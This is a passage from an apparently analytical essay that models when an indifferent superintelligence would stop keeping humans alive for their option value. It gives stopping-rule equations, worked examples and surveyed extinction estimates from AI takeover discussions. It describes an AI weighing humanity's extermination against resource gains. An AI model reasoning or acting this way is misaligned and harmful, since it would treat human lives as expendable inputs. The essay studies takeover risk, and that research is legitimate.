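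This is why the commenter who feared that the 2023 letter might make terrible suffering more likely described it as exchanging "X-risk for S-risk", meaning existential risk, which includes extinction, for the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. The commenter wasn't confident that the letter changed either risk much. The exchange would happen if the argument persuaded an AI to spare people it would otherwise have killed quickly, and the AI then kept them in conditions worse than death. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no wish to be cruel, but it would treat people cruelly if that produced more paperclips.

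How much suffering was possible would depend on what the AI kept. A habitat for 5,000 people could hold at most that many victims at a time. Brain scans could be worse, because whoever had them could run any number of copies. Genomes and frozen embryos can't suffer unless someone turns them into people. Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering might therefore prefer the AI to keep only genomes and embryos, or nothing, while someone who wanted to save the people now alive would want it to keep everyone. In the worked example, the AI does best by keeping a few thousand captives, which neither of them would choose.

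## When waiting stops paying

An AI that keeps humans for their option value, whether eight billion or a few thousand, has to decide repeatedly whether to continue. The two-period model covers only the first year, with a fixed chance of discovering a use for them. Over a longer time that chance should fall, because each year the AI looks for a use without finding one is evidence that none exists.

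### The stopping rule

To extend the model, divide time into very short periods and let r be the AI's discount rate, which is roughly the fraction of a gain's value that it loses by getting it a year later. (The discount factor of 0.99 in the earlier example corresponds to an r of about 0.01.) The AI should keep waiting as long as

discovery rate × (V − k) > c + r·k

V is still the value of the use, k is the gain from killing everyone, and c is the yearly holding cost. The left side is what the AI expects to gain per year by waiting, and the right side is its total loss per year from waiting.

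Suppose the AI starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a use for humans exists. If one does, the AI finds it at a rate of h per year, so an h of 0.1 means that the search takes ten years on average. The discovery rate is h multiplied by the AI's current estimate that a use exists. By Bayes' rule, after t years without a discovery, that estimate is

0.1·e^(−ht) / (0.1·e^(−ht) + 0.9)

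With h at 0.1, it falls from 10 per cent to 3.9 per cent after ten years and 1.5 per cent after twenty.

Now take k = 1, V = 30 and c = r = 0.01, so that the AI loses 0.02 a year by waiting. At first the discovery rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the AI expects to gain 0.29 a year by waiting. After about 28 years its estimate has fallen to 0.7 per cent and the expected gain to 0.02, which no longer exceeds the loss, so the AI kills everyone.

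This plan is worth about 3.06 to the AI at the outset, compared with 1 for killing everyone immediately. But the AI finds a use for humans in only about 9.4 per cent of cases and kills them in all the others. In one case in 160, a use exists but the AI kills everyone before finding it.

If q is the AI's first estimate that a use exists and C is the total yearly cost, c + r·k, the waiting time is

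T = (1/h) · ln[ q/(1 − q) · (h·(V − k) − C)/C ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the AI shouldn't wait at all. The table keeps the other figures fixed and varies how fast the AI learns.

| Average time to find a use, if one exists | How long the AI waits | Chance that it finds a use |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | Not at all | 0 |
| 100 years | 41 years | 3.3% |
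| 50 years | 57 years | 6.8% |
| 10 years | 28 years | 9.4% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 9.9% |
| 5 weeks | 9 months | 10.0% |

A very slow learner kills everyone immediately because it has too little chance of finding a reason to keep them alive. Beyond a certain speed, though, faster learners wait less, because they conclude sooner from a fruitless search that they don't need us. This is a problem for the letters to future AIs, which ask the AI to wait because it will learn so much.

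Lowering the cost of keeping humans alive extends the wait surprisingly little. When the search takes ten years on average, each tenfold cut in the total cost adds about 23 years. If the cost were a billion times lower, the AI would wait about 235 years. The wait also depends on the AI's first estimate: it would be 50 years if the AI began at 50 per cent, but less than four if it began at 1 per cent.

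### What the AI would give up

Estimates of what it would take to spare humans are all tiny shares of the AI's resources, but not all of the same resource. The sunlight figure below is from Yudkowsky (2024), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

| Estimate | What the AI does | Share it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* | Spares humans instead of killing them | Between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources |
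| Redwood Research | Keeps people physically alive | Probably well under a billionth of what AIs will eventually reach |
| Redwood Research | Keeps only uploads | About a trillionth of the same |
| Turchin | Moves everyone into space habitats | Under 1 in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the Solar System |
| Yudkowsky | Leaves a gap in its Dyson sphere so that sunlight reaches the Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's output |

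Christiano and Greenblatt think the main drawback for the AI of keeping humans alive is delay. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth fit for people would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year, and he considered the energy it could get by burning the biosphere negligible in comparison. He thought that people who expect AI to develop much more abruptly, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should put the delay at hours or days. Greenblatt's guess is similar to Christiano's: probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

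Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, because the region that probes could still reach is shrinking. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years and falls by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. In a month, the AI loses one part in 66 billion. Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth corresponds to delays from five and a half years down to two days.

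If expanding aliens keep whatever they reach first, the yearly loss is about 3f/D, where D is the average distance between civilisations in light years and f is their expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. If civilisations are a billion light years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, the loss is about one part in 330 million per year.

Yudkowsky gives his figure for sunlight to argue that an AI won't spare humans just because sparing them would take a tiny share of its resources. He compares the AI with Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it. Even if he gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. He might spend the money on something he wanted,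 but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

People sometimes answer that humans could pay for their sunlight by trading with the AI. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia concentrates on buns and Sylvania on hot dogs, they can trade and need only 25 and 45 hours. But this calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's land and produce more on it than Sylvania could offer in trade, it would do better by taking the land.

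Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute the option value argument, because in that argument the AI might get something it wants in return for keeping humans alive. It would have to weigh the possible discovery against the resources it gives up, and the size of the universe affects both. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 16 galaxies, and a paperclip maximizer wouldn't consider that trivial just because it could have billions more. But a discovery it could apply everywhere would also be worth a lot to it.

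Suppose protecting people delays the AI by a month, which loses it a quarter of a galaxy on average, and the AI has a 10 per cent chance of eventually finding a use for them. Protecting them is then worthwhile only if that use would be worth at least 2.5 galaxies. An AI with 16.5 billion galaxies would gain that much from anything that raised its paperclip output by one part in 6.6 billion. Scientific knowledge might do this, but the labour of a few thousand captives near one star could not.

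Much of the loss from keeping people alive comes early. An AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume. The shelters would then use few resources, so the AI would gain little by killing the people inside. If the total yearly loss fell from 0.02 to 0.000002 in the example where the search takes ten years on average, the AI would wait about 120 years instead of 28. People's survival would therefore depend heavily on whether the AI thought they were worth the initial delay.

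### What could end the wait early

The calculation so far assumes that one AI, or a group that cooperates perfectly, can take its time. In a race, the AI would also have to consider what its rivals could take during a month's delay. If they took even 1 per cent of the reachable universe, the AI would lose about 660 million times as much from the delay as it would without rivals. Redwood Research's notes list an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate as one of the main ways a small motive to spare humans could fail.

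A race might also change what the AI needs from the Solar System. *Space races*, a report on settling the universe as fast as possible, says that an earlier plan for reaching every accessible galaxy needed only a small fraction of one solar system but did not prioritise speed. It examines what resources a faster plan would require, including when the competitor is another part of the same civilisation. An AI without rivals could use the slower plan and take its material from Mercury or the asteroids, while an AI in a race might want the Earth as well.

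Several AIs might also keep humans alive for too short a time because each hoped another would do it. Economists study this problem with "bandit" models, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may never produce a reward. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a game in which several players face this choice. When the players' strategies depend only on their current beliefs, they experiment less than would be best for the group, because each prefers to learn from the others' experiments. Likewise, an AI that kept humans alive would bear the whole burden of doing so, while other AIs might benefit from what it discovered. It would have more reason to keep them alive if it could keep its discoveries secret.

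An unambitious AI might not be in a hurry. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also create a more energetic one to do its work. Greenblatt argues that if only some AIs want rapid expansion, it will still happen unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

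Impatience shortens the wait even without rivals. In the example, raising the discount rate from 1 per cent to 10 per cent cuts the wait from 28 years to about ten, and above roughly 28 per cent the AI kills everyone immediately. But r·k measures only the loss from getting k later. If the AI has to postpone its entire expansion to protect people, the delay lowers the value of everything it will ever own. Suppose k is a billionth of that total. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, postponing everything for a month would then lose the AI about 830,000 times what it would gain by killing everyone. A use for living people worth thirty times that gain would be far too small to make up for the loss.

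Greenblatt's standard of patience is therefore very strict. He counts an AI as impatient if it would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay, a discount rate of about 0.001 per cent a year. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over. They may care less about a reward that is years away, and may be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

Soares worries that humans might build a second superintelligence, and that risk could also lead the AI to stop waiting. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion while spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant thought that running several superintelligent police for each person would not take much more energy than the person's own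 metabolism.

These numbers are low, but the AI has an enormous amount to lose. If k is a billionth of its resources, a one in a billion chance of losing everything is as bad for it as giving up all of k. To keep this danger below the 0.02 in the example, it would have to get the yearly chance of losing everything below one in 50 billion. It might manage that if it only had to prevent a few thousand people in a sealed habitat from building another AI, but probably not if it left eight billion people on a planet full of computers.

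The AI might also make a mistake. In the example, it would kill everyone immediately if it initially put the probability that a use for humans existed below 0.7 per cent when it should have been 10 per cent. Greenblatt's concern about tiny priorities applies here too, since an AI could understand that waiting was worthwhile and never get round to building the shelters. The same carelessness could help people already in shelters, because the AI might never get round to killing them, but they would die if nobody repaired the air supply.

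### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt tries to quantify all of this by considering three causes of death separately. His overall guesses are a 25 per cent chance of extinction and about half of people dead.

The largest threat is industrial expansion, which he expects to kill everyone unless the AI has a motive to prevent it. He gives about an 85 per cent chance that it has at least a small motive, either because it cares slightly about people or because somebody else, such as aliens, would reward it for sparing people. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because of impatience, a race or error. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AI has a small motive and that the motive is enough.

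He then makes two adjustments. First, there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI has a large motive to keep people alive, meaning that it would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to do so, and this would probably overcome most of the obstacles. Second, some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction.

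The second cause is an AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to change them in ways that amount to killing them. Greenblatt would count it as death if, for example, the AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might acquire some strange preference about them, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably drop such a preference on reflection. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat.

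The third cause is the takeover itself. A weaker AI may have to kill more people to be confident of winning, and a series of failed attempts by different AIs could kill many people before one succeeds. But killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
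| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The takeover figures assume that expansion has not already caused extinction. The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. This adds 26 percentage points, bringing expected deaths to about half of all people.

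Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic, and put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent. Christiano's estimate in the earlier discussion was close to the original one. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions, rather than a 99 per cent chance. Another commenter there gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two in three chance that it would then kill everyone, but later lowered these figures.

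The estimate of 85 per cent for a small motive is the easiest to dispute. One reader of the notes would go no higher than 10 to 15 per cent. He gave 1 per cent to preferences from training, 1 per cent to acausal trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 per cent to aliens, which includes the AI keeping humans in case it can trade them later. He doubted that many aliens would be kind in the way required, that is, sad about the loss of humans even if trillions of other happy beings existed.

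Greenblatt's 25 per cent doesn't apply to the AI considered here, which by assumption doesn't care about people at all. By his reasoning, if the AI also has no hope of payment, everyone dies unless it has some other motive to spare them. Option value could be that motive, though in his scheme it would probably count as a small one. A small motive could protect people from industrial expansion, where the AI can spare them with little delay. But he doesn't expect small motives to prevent many deaths during the takeover or to restrain an AI that wants people dead.

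### Whether waiting could last forever

Turchin claims that an AI will always do better to keep some humans alive. He writes the value of preserving them as

(satisfying the owners of the simulation) + (other uses of humans) + (keeping acausal deals) − (removing the risk from humans) − (their atoms and habitat)

and argues that this remains above zero at every stage of the AI's existence. The first and third terms depend on the bargains between AIs and simulators, which have their own problems. The option value argument concerns the second term. Turchin concedes that it is small and speculative, but he expects the value of human atoms to shrink too. To an AI that has colonised half of the Galaxy, the Earth is worth much less than it was to an AI that had nowhere else to go.

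He offers no calculation to show that the value of humans always shrinks more slowly. At one point he thinks it "safe to say" that humans are worth 1 per cent of all the resources available to the AI, because they have many possible uses that are hard to evaluate. That difficulty could equally be a reason to think that nobody knows what humans are worth to the AI.

The claim that atoms lose value as an AI expands also gives only limited support for keeping humans alive. The Earth becomes a smaller share of the AI's property as it acquires more planets, but a paperclip maximizer can still make as many paperclips from it as before. An AI that cared less about each extra paperclip would value the Earth less as its property grew, but it would also value a discovery about humans less if the discovery only helped it make more paperclips.

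Even if what mattered were Earth's value relative to everything the AI controls, that value would eventually fall too slowly to justify waiting. While the AI expands at the speed of light, the volume it controls grows with the cube of time, so Earth's share falls to an eighth each time the elapsed time doubles. In the example where the search takes ten years on average, the AI's estimate of the probability that humans are useful halves about every seven years, which is eventually a faster decline. Exponential growth in the AI's industry might keep waiting worthwhile at first, but it couldn't do so forever.

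Suppose, more generously, that the AI gains nothing by killing everyone, so k is zero. Keeping people alive still has a holding cost of 0.01 a year, and the AI stops doing it after 35 years instead of 28. The people then die because nobody supplies their air or shields them from the AI's industry.

An AI that expects the value of human atoms to fall may also have a reason to use them before that happens. If k is going to drop by a tenth over the next year, an AI that waits loses 0.1 in the example, five times what it usually loses by waiting. It would still wait at first, because it expects to gain 0.29. Turchin acknowledges that atoms are worth most to a young AI, which may want bodies as a convenient source of carbon. He also writes that if the AI is in a rush to build a large Dyson sphere, the Earth as a planet is doomed.

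One commenter on the letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* replied in the role of an AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. This AI agreed that it would probably keep humans in some form until it knew they were no help, since they needed few resources. But its top priority was working out its strategy, and it expected to be able to think of everything eventually. "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long," it warned, unless humans were useful for some more concrete reason.

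The stopping rule supports the commenter if there is a fixed question about whether humans are useful and the AI is good at answering it. It gives a different answer if new possibilities keep arising. Suppose that in any year when no use for humans exists, there is a chance n that one comes into being, perhaps because the AI has taken on a new project or met something unfamiliar. Its estimate then stops falling at a certain level, and the discovery rate settles at n, however fast it learns. It should wait forever if

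n·(V − k) > c + r·k

which in the example requires a new use about once every 1,450 years. This is the best case for something like Turchin's conclusion. It requires that the world continue to surprise a superintelligence in ways that happen to involve humans, and each surprise has to be worth thirty times the gain from killing them.

The AI could also deliberately create new uses for humans. Kudinova (2023) analyses a bandit model in which the player can invest in turning a bad prospect into a good one. The player's confidence no longer has to keep falling, and may get stuck at a level where the player keeps investing forever without success. A dominant AI might similarly keep humans alive indefinitely while breeding or training them for some ability that it lacked.

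The AI can also wait longer if it knows when its answer will arrive. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular alien civilisation wants humans, and that the AI's probes will find out on a fixed date. Hearing nothing before that date is not evidence against a use for humans, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent. With the figures from the example, the AI would wait up to about 90 years, three times as long as it would continue an uncertain search.

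First contact is unlikely to be that close. If it were 50 million years away, even an AI that didn't discount the future would wait only if what it gave up each year to keep humans alive was less than about one 17-millionth of what it would gain by killing them.
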